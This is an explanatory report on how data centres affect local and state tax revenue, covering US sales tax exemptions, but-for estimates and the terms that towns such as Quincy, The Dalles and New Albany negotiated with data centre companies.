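Some states, including Illinois, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, do not tax business equipment, so servers there are generally exempt from local property tax. In Prince William, the average turnkey building is assessed at about $400 million and taxed about $4 million a year. If Virginia did not tax equipment, that would be most of what the county received, however many servers the owner installed. The revenue would be steadier, though, because buildings lose value much more slowly than computers.

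A reduction in state aid to schools can offset part of the tax revenue from a data centre. Many states decide how much each school district needs, estimate how much the district could raise from its own property at a standard tax rate, and pay the difference. When a data centre adds to the total value of a district's taxable property, the state expects the district to raise more and so pays less.

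Suppose a data centre adds $1 billion of taxable value to a school district with a 1% tax rate, and the state's aid formula uses a standard rate of 0.6%. The district collects another $10 million a year but loses $6 million in state aid, so it gains only $4 million. If the district has agreed to an abatement and collects only 30% of the tax, it receives $3 million. It still loses $6 million in aid if the formula counts the full value, which leaves the schools $3 million a year worse off. States can prevent this by leaving abated property out of the formula, and a council should check whether its state does so before agreeing to an abatement.

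The effect on school aid varies by state. Under Maine's formula, towns with more valuable property must contribute more to their schools, so part of the $6 million a year that Jay hopes to collect could replace state aid. Virginia's formula counts land, buildings, residents' income and retail sales, but not servers, so the equipment tax in Loudoun and Prince William has no direct effect on their school aid. A district that already receives the minimum aid can lose little more.

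Low assessments also reduce revenue, but less visibly. Prince William values a five-year-old server at 5% of its price, even if the company still uses it and could sell it for more. In 2025, Loudoun's tax commissioner hired consultants to compare the county's schedules with market prices, and then lengthened the schedule for data centre equipment because of what they found, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The change raised the first-year value from 50% of cost to 60% but lowered the fourth-year value from 20% to 15%. This benefits a county where companies keep buying equipment, but could reduce revenue in one whose data centres are ageing. Small counties may not have staff who can do such a study or argue with a company's valuers when it appeals.

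A data centre can also need expensive public works before it pays much tax. Lorries damage roads during construction, some cooling systems need new water mains, and a volunteer fire brigade may need equipment and training for battery fires. Loudoun can spread such costs over many buildings, but a small county with one site cannot. Spending $20 million on a water main for the data centre in the server example would use up nearly two years of the steady $10.8 million a year. Many councils avoid this by making the developer pay for the pipes and roads, which is often worth more to a small county than a slightly higher tax rate.

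### Business rates in England

In England, the main local tax on a data centre is business rates. Government valuers estimate the yearly rent the property could fetch, called its rateable value. Central government sets the percentage of this value that the owner or tenant pays. The valuation can include some fixed equipment, such as power and cooling systems that serve the building, but it excludes the servers, so installing new ones in an existing data centre doesn't directly increase the bill.

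The council collects business rates, but since 2013 councils in most of England have together kept half of the rates from their area and passed the other half to central government. A data centre with a rateable value of £10 million, taxed at about 50 pence in the pound, would pay about £5 million a year, of which local authorities would keep about £2.5 million. Where there are both district and county councils, the district would get 40% of the total, or about £2 million, and most of the remaining £500,000 would go to the county.

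Central government also moves money from councils with high business rates revenue to those with greater needs. A council keeps part of any growth in this revenue above a baseline, though a levy can reduce its share further. From time to time the government resets the baseline, as it did in April 2026, and includes the extra revenue in the national calculation of what each council needs. A council can therefore benefit for several years if its data centre opens just after a reset, but may gain almost nothing if it opens just before.

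In enterprise zones and on freeport tax sites, however, local authorities can keep all the growth in business rates for 25 years, which makes a data centre there worth much more to the local budget. Elsewhere, an English council stands to gain less than Loudoun, but it is also better protected, because a national safety net makes up part of the loss if its business rates income falls too far.

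## Tax exemptions: what they cost and whether they change where data centres are built

Loudoun and Prince William counties tax servers every year, but Virginia waives the sales tax on buying them. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) counts 38 states with some kind of tax incentive for data centres. The exemptions now cost Virginia, Texas and Georgia more than $1 billion a year each. Whether the states get that money back depends mainly on how many data centres would have been built there without the exemptions.

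### How an exemption works

A company that registers its data centre with the Texas Comptroller, who collects state taxes, can buy equipment without paying the 6.25% state sales tax. It gives each seller a certificate with its registration number and still pays local sales tax, according to the Comptroller. On $1 billion of servers, the state gives up $62.5 million. The exemption can last up to 20 years, so the state gives up a similar sum when the company replaces the servers. Texas also exempts cooling systems, generators, office equipment and electricity. Most states with an exemption still tax the electricity.

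To get Virginia's sales tax exemption, a company must sign an agreement with VEDP, the state's economic development agency, that sets a minimum investment and number of jobs. The exemption covers servers, chillers and backup generators, including replacements, but not general improvements to the building. Georgia waives both state and local sales tax, including on some building materials. Companies there have seven years to reach the required investment, and the state can demand a bond of up to $20 million in case they fall short.

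### Why the cost outran the forecasts

When Texas legislators created their exemption in 2013 and widened it in 2015, state analysts predicted "no significant fiscal impact", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022, so the prediction was roughly right for several years. The annual cost passed $150 million in 2023 and will be at least $1.3 billion this year. In 2023 the comptroller's office expected the exemption to cost about $180 million in the 2027–28 budget period, but in 2025 it raised that forecast to more than $3 billion.

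That forecast is already out of date. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Brad Reynolds, the office's chief revenue estimator, told senators in July that the state had approved 59 more data centres this year and expected about ten more each month.

Georgia revised its forecast even sooner. In May 2025 the state expected to waive $327 million in sales tax for data centres in fiscal 2026. Eight months later it raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

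Data centre operators in Virginia reported that tax exemptions saved them $1.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives a figure of $1.6 billion for fiscal 2025. The $1.9 billion includes local sales tax, which may explain part of the difference.

These costs are hard to forecast because an exemption has no fixed budget. Legislators set the tax rate and the conditions, but companies decide how much to spend, and AI has greatly increased their spending on servers. A state can stop awarding grants when the money runs out, but it has to change the law to stop an exemption.

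Poor records make these exemptions harder to evaluate. When the University of Georgia first studied the state's exemption in 2022, so few companies had used it that taxpayer privacy law prevented the researchers from publishing the companies' tax data. Pennsylvania used to refund the tax after a purchase but switched in 2021 to waiving it upfront, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Refund claims show the state exactly how much tax it has given up, but the tax office may have no record of waived payments.

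### Is a waived tax a subsidy?

Good Jobs First, a left-leaning research group that tracks business subsidies, argues that states have lost control of this spending. Its report *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) identified at least ten states that each lost more than $100 million a year. The group's 2026 update found that 14 states did not disclose their losses at all. Kasia Tarczynska, who wrote the update, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that legislators had designed the exemptions before the AI boom and should always include an expiry date.

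Good Jobs First's totals show how much tax companies did not pay. That is more than the states lost if some of the data centres came only because of the exemption, since those would have paid the state nothing if they had gone elsewhere. University of Georgia researchers, in their evaluation for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, point out that the group appears to assume every data centre would have come anyway.

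The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that the exemption is a subsidy. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, argues that a sales tax should apply to what households consume, not to what businesses use to produce it. States generally follow this principle for factories. Forty-six states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax, nearly all of them without asking manufacturers to promise jobs. Only two states exempt all data centres automatically. Walczak says the others made companies apply for the same treatment and described it as an incentive.

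Taxing business equipment can also lead to tax on top of tax, which economists call pyramiding. If a cloud company pays $6 million in sales tax on servers and passes the cost on to a chain of clothes shops, the shops may add it to their prices. At a 6% tax rate, their customers then pay another $360,000 in sales tax on that $6 million. The tax can even raise the price of goods that a state has chosen not to tax, such as groceries, because supermarkets and farms use cloud computing too.

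Walczak is right that a server is production equipment, and the comparison with factories is a good reason not to single out data centres for a tax that no other producer pays. But the argument is about how to design a sales tax, so it is little help in deciding how a state should replace the lost revenue. When a state exempts $33 billion of purchases a year, as Virginia does, someone else has to pay more or receive less. The argument also does not justify every exemption in the current laws. Texas, for example, exempts data centres' office equipment, which manufacturers usually pay tax on.

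Walczak's reasoning also implies that states should drop the job conditions, since factories do not have to meet any. But states introduced these exemptions to attract investment and jobs, so it is fair to check whether they worked.

### Job conditions and audits in Texas

To qualify for a tax exemption in Texas, the owner of a data centre of more than 100,000 square feet must create 20 jobs that pay at least 120% of the local median salary, and invest $200 million over five years. A separate category for data centres above 250,000 square feet requires 40 jobs, $500 million of investment and a payment to reserve 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. If the owner spent the minimum $500 million entirely on exempt goods, the state could waive up to $31 million, or about $780,000 per job. The job requirement does not rise with further investment, so a campus costing more than $31 billion, like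 the one in Abilene, would still need only 40 jobs.

Some companies have missed even these targets. Reynolds told senators that being unable to justify 20 employees "tells you how little employment is really stemming from this", according to KTTZ (2026). JLARC's ratio of one worker for every 5,000 square feet implies 20 workers in the smallest eligible building. But about half of the workers in that ratio are contractors, so a company could fall short if it outsources much of its security and maintenance and the state counts only the company's direct employees.

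Texas has certified 138 data centres for its tax exemption and selected only about 20 for audit. Six of those 20 had broken the exemption's conditions. Holland & Knight reports that all six missed the jobs requirement, but The Texas Tribune's more detailed account says at least four did. Another building was too small, and a sixth company reported that its power agreement had fallen through. Some audits are still under way, according to KTTZ, so the number of violators could rise.

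The 30% failure rate cannot be applied to all 138 certified data centres, because most are too new to check. Companies receive the tax break immediately but have five years to create the jobs. Those that fail must repay the tax, and one company that gave up its certification had to return nearly $5.6 million. Repayment recovers the state's money, but a town that counted on the jobs gets nothing from it.

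### The but-for share

The but-for share is the share of investment that would not have come to a place without the tax incentive. The state gives up tax unnecessarily on the rest, which is 10% of the investment if the but-for share is 90%, and 70% if it is 30%.

In its 2019 review of Virginia's tax exemption, JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, estimated that 90% of the data centre investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia otherwise. It reasoned that companies had other places to go because competition between states had grown over the previous decade. The University of Georgia used the 90% figure in its 2022 evaluation of Georgia's exemption because it had too little data of its own. In 2025 the university estimated the share for Georgia at 30%.

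The Georgia researchers based the new estimate on a national database of data centres. They used a statistical method called fixed effects, which removes the influence of anything about a place that stays constant over time, such as its distance from the coast. They also adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers, which can change. The 30% comes from the link that remained between the exemption and data centre activity.

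This is better evidence than a figure taken from elsewhere, but still uncertain. The researchers did not have employment figures for every data centre, so they estimated employment from floor area. They also did not publish the regression results or a margin of error. A state may introduce an exemption just as companies are becoming interested in the state, and fixed effects cannot correct for that timing.

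Research on incentives in general suggests that they change a smaller share of decisions. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that 75% to 98% of companies that received incentives would have made the same decision without them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). This means the incentives changed the decisions of 2% to 25% of those companies. Data centres could be more sensitive to tax exemptions than the average company because they need few local customers or workers and spend heavily on equipment. A 6% sales tax on $10 billion of servers comes to $600 million.

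Companies compare tax offers only among sites that already meet their other requirements, so an exemption can decide between two good sites but can't make an unsuitable one suitable. This helps explain why the estimates differ so much. The Georgia researchers report that in 2009, after Apple showed more interest in Virginia, North Carolina quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia responded with an exemption of its own.

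The effect of an exemption also depends on how many other states offer one. Introducing an exemption gave a state an advantage when few others had one, but now that most do, it mainly prevents a disadvantage. A state that repealed its exemption alone could lose a larger share of projects than the 30% figure for Georgia. If every state repealed its exemption at once, far fewer projects would move, because companies would have nowhere cheaper to go within the country.

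Bahar and Wright found that incentives equalled about 2% of investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62% in counties with colocation centres. A saving of 2% is unlikely to outweigh a long wait for electricity, which suggests that incentives matter less to hyperscale companies. The 62% figure is much harder to interpret, because a sales tax exemption cannot save a company more than the tax rate on what it buys. The figure must include other kinds of help, or result from comparing many years of incentives with an incomplete record of investment.

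Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, which suggests it can do without them, although this did not cover state sales tax exemptions. The evidence leaves a wide range for the share of data centre investment that would not have happened without exemptions, but 90% looks too high for a market like Northern Virginia, which already has the fibre, suppliers and trained workers.

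### Virginia's calculation

Figures in the Virginia Department of Taxation's 2026 filing can be used to show how much the but-for share (*b*) matters. VEDP estimated that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would generate $5.35 billion (*R*) in state and local tax over five years, excluding the $3.23 billion (*C*) in waived sales tax.

With the exemption, governments collect *R*. Without it, only a share of the investment, 1 − *b*, would come to Virginia, but those companies would pay sales tax as well as the other taxes. Governments would then collect (1 − *b*)(*R* + *C*). The gain from the exemption is the difference:

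gain = *R* − (1 − *b*)(*R* + *C*) = *bR* − (1 − *b*)*C*

The first part, *bR*, is revenue from data centres that the exemption attracted. The second, (1 − *b*)*C*, is tax waived for companies that would have come anyway. Virginia's governments gain about $4.5 billion with JLARC's share of 90%, but lose about $0.7 billion with Georgia's 30%. They break even at a share of about 38%.

VEDP used 90% too, but reported a gain of only $1.25 billion. It correctly calculated that governments would collect $858 million without the exemption, but compared this with *R* minus *C*, or $2.11 billion. It should have used *R*, the $5.35 billion that governments expect to receive, because waiving a tax does not require them to pay anything out. Subtracting *C* treats the exemption as if Virginia had collected the other taxes and then paid companies $3.23 billion. VEDP therefore understated the gain implied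 by its own assumptions by $3.23 billion. The filing comes close to acknowledging this in its list of limitations, which says that the real cost should exclude tax from data centres that would not have come.

The state and its local governments do not share the gain equally. Of the $5.35 billion, local governments receive $3.63 billion, mostly from property tax, and the state receives $1.72 billion. The state gives up most of the sales tax, however. Its own rate is 4.3%, and local and regional taxes bring the total to about 6% in the areas with most data centres. On the $54.8 billion of exempt purchases, the state's part comes to about $2.36 billion and the local and regional part to about $0.88 billion. Applying the same formula to each gives:

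| But-for share | State | Local and regional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$1.3 billion | +$3.2 billion | +$4.5 billion |
| 30% | −$1.1 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Share needed to break even | 58% | 19% | 38% |

The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding. At a but-for share of 30%, the state loses over $1 billion while local governments still gain. A county supervisor and a state legislator can therefore disagree about the exemption even if they accept the same evidence. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data centre company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption moves tax from the state to the local level. That is a fair description of Virginia, but residents of counties without data centres share the state's loss and get none of the property tax.

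VEDP's estimate of *R* may also be too high. It includes tax from people who already worked at the data centres, because VEDP assumes the buildings could close if companies stopped replacing their servers. Many of these workers appear in both the 2024 and 2025 calculations, which each cover five years, so VEDP seems to have counted some of their tax twice. If *R* were a fifth lower, the break-even share would rise from 38% to 43%.

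VEDP also left out local tax breaks and what governments spend on services for data centres and their workers. If those services cost $500 million over the five years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the break-even share would be 40%. But owners can keep paying property tax on a building long after the five years end, so the five-year figures may make the exemption look worse than it is. These adjustments all matter less than whether the but-for share is 30% or 90%.

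### Georgia's 4% return

Georgia's evaluation gives a much worse result, partly because its main calculation counts only the state's own revenue. The University of Georgia researchers estimated that the state gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025. The governor's budget office puts the total at more than $1 billion, but the researchers' figure covers only one of Georgia's two exemption programmes and leaves out local sales tax. They credited the exemption with 30% of the state tax from data centres, a share worth $34.6 million from construction and $6.9 million from operations. The state got back $41.5 million, or just under 9 cents for each dollar it waived.

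The auditors' summary for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts lists a "fiscal ROI", or return on investment, of 4%, but the figures beside it imply a return of 9%. The full report never calculates a 4% return. It does have "(4%)" in the heading of a table about other uses for the $474 million, which is probably a reference to Georgia's 4% state sales tax rate. Whoever prepared the summary may have mistaken that rate for the return.

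Even the estimated 9% return is too low if the but-for share, meaning the share of data centre activity that depends on the exemption, really is 30%. The researchers counted only 30% of the new revenue but charged the exemption with the whole $474.2 million. That sum includes tax Georgia would not have collected anyway, because without the exemption those data centres would have gone to another state. Georgia gave up only the other 70%, or $332 million. The return is then 12.5 cents on the dollar and the net loss about $290 million, compared with the researchers' $433 million. Georgia would need a but-for share of about 77% to recover its money from state taxes alone. Counting local property tax would lower that threshold for the public sector as a whole.

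The summary needed a larger correction in January 2026. The first version attributed 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs to the exemption. The corrected figures were 8,505 and 1,641, and the state did not explain the change, according to GPB (2026). The new figures are 30% of the old ones, so the first version had evidently attributed the jobs from every data centre in Georgia to the exemption. GPB noticed that the tables in the full report still had the higher figures, but these did not need correcting because the tables were meant to cover all data centres.

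The summary also gives a cost of $42,646 per job, which is one year's net loss divided by all 10,146 jobs, most of them in construction or at other businesses. The researchers estimated that data centres themselves had 1,873 permanent staff in 2025. Dividing the same loss by 30% of that number, about 560, gives roughly $770,000 per permanent job.

The same evaluation includes a figure much more favourable to the exemption. The researchers expected each dollar of net revenue the state gave up between 2018 and 2030 to produce $2.86 of value added, which is mainly wages and profits. They estimated that each dollar would have produced $1.32 if the state had collected it and spent it on schools and other services. The $2.86 is income for people and businesses, not tax revenue, so the state still loses revenue. Most of it comes from construction, and it is a gross figure from an input-output model.

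### What states did in 2026

Of the 38 states with data centre incentives, 28 considered reducing or ending them this year, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that a repeal could raise the cost of a data centre by more than 7%. An increase of that size is plausible where servers make up most of the cost and the combined sales tax rate is high.

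Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because the Senate wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions. Legislators eventually kept the exemption and introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centres use. According to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026), it is the first statewide tax of its kind. The tax began on 1 July 2026, is due to end on 30 June 2028 and is capped at $600 million a year (Holland & Knight, 2026).

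A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe about $9.6 million a year in tax. The industry would reach the $600 million cap if it drew an average of about 6.2 gigawatts. Even at the cap, the state would recover less than a third of the $1.9 billion that operators saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. But the tax also applies to data centres that are already running, which cannot easily move.

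Washington made a narrower change. From July it stopped exempting replacement servers and ended the exemption for data centres that qualified by refurbishing a building (Venable, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, 2026). The governor's office expects the change for replacement servers to raise $60 million a year. Replacement servers are a sensible place to start, because a company that already has a working building, power and fibre has strong reasons to stay. The share of spending that depends on the exemption is probably lower for replacement servers than for a new campus. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*, 2026). The legislature has not yet approved the proposal.

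Ohio's governor stopped granting new exemptions. Walczak opposes such changes on principle, and the Georgia researchers warn that tax uncertainty can discourage companies that plan campuses over many years.

Reports conflict on whether Pennsylvania's legislature has passed a repeal of the state's data centre tax exemption. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) says it did so in late June. The House did vote that month to revoke the exemption, with support from both parties (*State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026). But Direct Message News reported in September that although both chambers had passed repeal language, no bill had reached the governor. Both accounts could be true if the chambers passed different bills, because a bill becomes law only after both approve the same text. The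 exemption was therefore still in force in mid-September, and Amazon was using it.

Texas legislators will consider the state's tax exemption for data centres when they meet in January 2027. Senator Joan Huffman, who voted for it in 2013 and now chairs the finance committee, has promised a bill to reform or repeal it. The Data Center Coalition warns that full repeal could end the growth of the state's data centre market. Legislators will also have to decide whether to change the rules for projects that already have the exemption. The owners of those projects budgeted for the tax break when they chose Texas, but they are also the least able to move elsewhere if it is withdrawn.

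## What host towns negotiated and what they did with the money

States decide sales tax exemptions, but towns and counties usually negotiate property tax. Several small places have negotiated with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Meta for more than ten years, long enough for the oldest tax breaks to expire and for residents to see what the money bought. None of these cases has a comparison group, so changes in wages or poverty rates there don't show what the data centres caused.

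### Quincy, which gave no local tax break

Quincy, Washington, was known for apples and potatoes until Microsoft and Yahoo began building there about twenty years ago. La Corte and Lieb report in *Revenue soars in Washington town that became data center hub* that cheap hydropower attracted the companies, which came without any local property tax break.

The first money came from construction. Quincy's sales tax revenue rose from about $800,000 in 2006 to more than $4 million in both 2007 and 2008, according to The Daily Herald's *Data fuels Quincy’s boom*. Later gains came from property tax. The Daily Herald later reported that between 1998 and 2018 the total value of property in the city grew from $217 million to $2.7 billion, and yearly property tax revenue from $839,300 to $4.29 million. The tax base grew twelvefold but revenue only fivefold because the city cut its rate. At the 1998 rate,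 it would have collected about $10.4 million in 2018.

The property tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of value in 2006 to 88 cents in a recent year, according to the Tulsa Flyer. At those rates, the tax on a $300,000 house drops from $936 to $264, although, as in Loudoun County, part of the cut only offsets rising house prices. The data centres also pay the lower rate. If they own more than half of the taxable property, they get more than half of the benefit, which makes a rate cut an expensive way to help residents.

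The data centres probably do own that much. The Tulsa Flyer reports that they pay 57% of the school district's property tax, and a state legislator from Quincy told Michigan Public (2025) that they pay about 75% of the town's. The figures may refer to different areas, since a school district can extend well beyond the city.

In 2019 the district opened a high school for 930 students with a 550-seat performing arts centre. The Tulsa Flyer puts the cost at $65 million, and the Better Cities Project, citing CNN, at $120 million. A new hospital opened in May 2025. The Washington Department of Revenue (2025) also lists a city hall, a public market and a fire station that lowered insurance premiums. About 80% of the streets now have pavements for pedestrians. The city also needed more than the 3.2 million gallons of water a day it had the right to use, so it planned a treatment plant that could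 process up to 5 million gallons a day and supply recycled water to the data centres.

According to Microsoft, Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2023, and the surrounding county's population grew by almost 33% over two decades. The Better Cities Project gives a poverty rate of 6.2% for 2024, but poverty is unlikely to have halved again in a year, and surveys of small towns have large margins of error. The fall to 13.1% has several possible causes. The national economy was recovering from the 2008 recession, and a poverty rate also falls when better-paid people move in, even if no poor household earns more. Microsoft employs about 400 people in the area and expects nearly 700, including contractors, by the end of 2026.

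### Fixed fees in Prineville

Oregon's enterprise zones exempt a data centre from property tax during construction and for up to 15 years afterwards if the company meets conditions on investment, jobs and wages, according to OPB's *Amazon Expanding Data Centers In NE Oregon, Reaping Massive Tax Breaks*. Local officials can ask for a fee in return.

In 2012 Apple agreed to pay $150,000 a year for 15 years in place of property tax on a $250 million data centre in Prineville, a former timber town. It also promised at least 35 jobs at 150% of the county's average wage, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Invest $250 Million at Oregon Data Center Site* (2012). The annual fee is 0.06% of the investment, and an ordinary property tax of 1% would have raised $2.5 million in the first year, more than the fee raises in all 15. A fixed fee also doesn't rise when the company adds servers. Apple and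 Meta have together invested more than $8 billion in Prineville, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislature in favour of enterprise zones.

Prineville gained more from electricity. Power customers there pay a franchise fee that the power company passes to the city, so the city's income rises as the data centres use more power. The fees brought in $340,964 in 2009, before the data centres arrived, according to OPB. They now bring in more than the city's property tax and help pay for public safety. A town that exempts data centres from property tax can still collect a charge on a resource they use heavily, such as electricity.

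According to the same testimony, the data centres brought more than 500 permanent jobs and more than 1,000 construction jobs, many of which have lasted over a decade. That is a substantial gain for a town that once had at least five lumber mills. But WFAE (2017) reported that rents rose by more than 56% in four years, and blamed data centre construction. One resident with a budget of $850 a month found a "grungy" home at $1,080.

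### Payments in place of tax in The Dalles

Google's first data centre in The Dalles, on the Columbia River, opened in 2006. It paid no property tax for 15 years and is now on the ordinary tax rolls. Later ones have different terms, as payments listed in Columbia Community Connection's *Google tax deals pour millions into Wasco County* show:

| Google data centre | Paid in 2025 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
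| First | $4.7 million | Ordinary property tax since the exemption ended |
| Second | $0.8 million | Fee until it joins the tax rolls in 2031–32 |
| Third | $1.81 million | Fee until it joins the tax rolls in 2034–35 |
| Fourth | $9.81 million | Agreement signed in 2021 |

The fourth data centre paid nearly four times as much as the second and third combined. It may well be larger, but the bargain is also better. The 2021 agreement uses Oregon's Strategic Investment Program, which exempts most of a large project's value for 15 years in exchange for several payments:

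- Google pays $3 million once for each data centre, which the city and county share.
- It pays ordinary property tax on part of the value.
- It pays a community service fee equal to 25% of the tax it has avoided, up to $2.5 million a year.
- It makes a guaranteed annual payment, based on 50% of the property tax due for the first project under the agreement and 60% for the next, according to Gorge Radio's *Wasco County Approves Google SIP; City Considers Monday*.

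The fourth data centre paid $9.8 million locally in 2025, according to Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*. The total included the maximum fee of $2.5 million, a guaranteed payment of $5.75 million and about $1.6 million in property tax.

The negotiated guaranteed payment brought in more than twice as much as the community service fee, which state law sets. The gap was wider across Oregon as a whole. In 2021 companies in the programme paid $10.5 million in statutory fees and more than $82 million in payments that local governments had negotiated, according to the Oregon Legislature.

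The city and county agreed to split their funds equally. City officials wanted to spend their half on water projects, while county commissioners discussed an endowment that would keep paying out after the agreement ends. Eleven local taxing districts, including the schools, share the community service fee. According to Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, Google also secured a guaranteed yearly water supply for two new buildings, and the city is now trying to enlarge its reservoir.

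Google is rebuilding its original campus in The Dalles and told Columbia Community Connection that it was not asking for another tax break (*Google says new 77,000-square-foot data center will receive no new tax incentives*). This supports the view that a company with an established site will often reinvest without one.

Oregon's school funding system makes it cheaper for a town to grant tax exemptions. Tax breaks cost the school district in The Dalles $7.87 million in 2024, or $2,764 per student, according to a Good Jobs First estimate quoted in Columbia Community Connection's *Tax Breaks, Water Use, School Cuts*. But Bend Source explains in a report on Prineville that Oregon redistributes school taxes across the state, so local schools bear only a small part of the loss. Most of it falls on students elsewhere in Oregon, who have no vote on the deal.

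### Minimum payments in New Albany

New Albany, Ohio, has hosted data centres since 2010 and now has more than 40. The city relies mainly on income tax, so a site with few workers brings in little revenue. It therefore requires each data centre to generate at least as much revenue for the city as the income tax from a new office building or modern factory would, according to News 5 Cleveland. In return, the owner gets a partial property tax abatement.

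New Albany sets a minimum annual payment for a project. After a three-year start-up period, the city adds up the income tax and other qualifying revenue from the project each year. If the total is below the minimum, the company pays the difference in cash or loses its abatement. Many companies start paying the difference once construction ends, according to the city's *City Finances*, presumably because the city stops collecting income tax from the builders.

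In tax year 2024, one company's data centres brought in as much revenue as the taxes on a $178 million payroll. That payroll would cover 1,780 workers earning $100,000 each, far more than most data centres employ. This revenue makes up for the taxes those workers would have paid, but not for what they would have spent in local restaurants and shops.

Fixed fees, percentage payments and minimum payments divide the risk differently. Suppose a data centre's ordinary property tax would be $10 million a year, but could rise to $20 million if the company expands or fall to $4 million if it lets its servers age. The town would receive:

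| Arrangement | Ordinary tax of $4 million | $10 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Payment equal to 50% of the tax | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 80% abatement with a minimum of $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $4 million |

A town does better with a percentage payment if the company expands and with a minimum payment in a bad year. It can ask for both, and The Dalles did something close to this with its share of the tax and guaranteed payment.

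### Community benefit agreements

In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises residents' groups specific benefits, such as local hiring, noise limits or a park, and the groups usually agree to support the project in return. Because the groups sign the contract, they can enforce it themselves. A city can instead write similar promises into its own agreement with the developer, but then residents depend on the city to enforce them.

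Cedar Rapids, Iowa, negotiated a "community betterment fund" with the data centre company QTS. For each phase of the project, QTS will pay $300,000 a year into the fund for up to 20 years, up to $18 million in total. The city council could spend the money on police, fire services or local charities. But the city will also refund 70% of the added property tax for 20 years, according to The Gazette. If a phase added $5 million a year in property tax, QTS would get back $3.5 million a year and pay $300,000 into the fund, less than a tenth of the refund.

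Cedar Rapids also agreed to refund 75% of the franchise fees on the data centres' electricity, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project*. Income of this kind rescued Prineville's budget.

### The price of jobs in Council Bluffs and Lenoir

Google announced its data centres in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Lenoir, North Carolina, in 2007. Council Bluffs has since become one of the company's largest sites. Axios' *Municipalities weigh economic benefits* (2025) reports that Google has received more than $36 million in tax incentives for its $5.5 billion campus there, which would be about 0.7% of the investment.

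The real total may be higher. *Bluffs City Council stands behind Google incentive request* (Hanson, 2015) reports that Google received a $19.8 million package for an expansion with 35 jobs, and *Google plans $600M data center expansion* (Business Record, 2022) reports another of $16.6 million for 31 jobs. Those two packages come to $36.4 million, or about $550,000 per promised job. The Axios figure therefore seems to leave out the $33 million that the city offered in 2007 (Iowa Public Radio, 2014).

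Google's *Council Bluffs, Iowa* reports that more than 900 people work at the site, including outside suppliers such as caterers and security guards. GlobeSt (2022) put the workforce at 250, which is probably Google's own staff. Peter Orazem, an economist at Iowa State University, told Axios that a town looking for jobs should compete for other industries, although future property tax revenue may still make a data centre worthwhile.

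In Lenoir, state and local governments offered Google a larger package, worth $254.7 million, for 210 jobs and $600 million of investment, according to Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*. That is $1.2 million per job and 42% of the promised investment. Google has since exceeded its promises, and Business North Carolina's *Google mulls $600M Lenoir expansion, aided by tax breaks* (2026) reports that 400 people work at the site.

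For a later expansion, Caldwell County and Lenoir offered Google grants equal to 50% of the tax on land and buildings and 85% of the tax on equipment for 20 years, according to Go Foothills' *Caldwell County and City of Lenoir approve economic development incentive for Google*. Google has to prove it has met its targets before it receives a grant. This is safer for the county than an exemption it would have to recover later, but the county keeps only $150,000 of every $1 million in equipment tax.

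Private-sector wages in Caldwell County have risen by 51.5% since 2015, according to Caldwell EDC's *Record-Breaking Private Sector Wage Growth*, which promotes the county as a place for data centres. Wages also rose nationally in those years, and 400 jobs could explain only a small part of the county-wide increase.

### Secrecy and small staffs

A company that builds data centres across the country knows what each town accepted. A small town negotiating its first deal usually has no comparable experience, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent officials from asking residents or neighbouring councils for help. WRAL reported that critics in Lenoir complained that governments had committed public money before the deal became public. Google said competition made the secrecy necessary. A company has reason to hide its plans while it is buying land, but that reason no longer applies once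 it owns the site.

The Cedar Rapids council approved incentives for a $576 million data centre without naming the company behind it (Payne, 2024, *Cedar Rapids City Council signs off on unnamed company’s ‘historic’ $576 million*). Residents therefore could not look up how the company had treated other towns, though councillors could still judge the tax terms.

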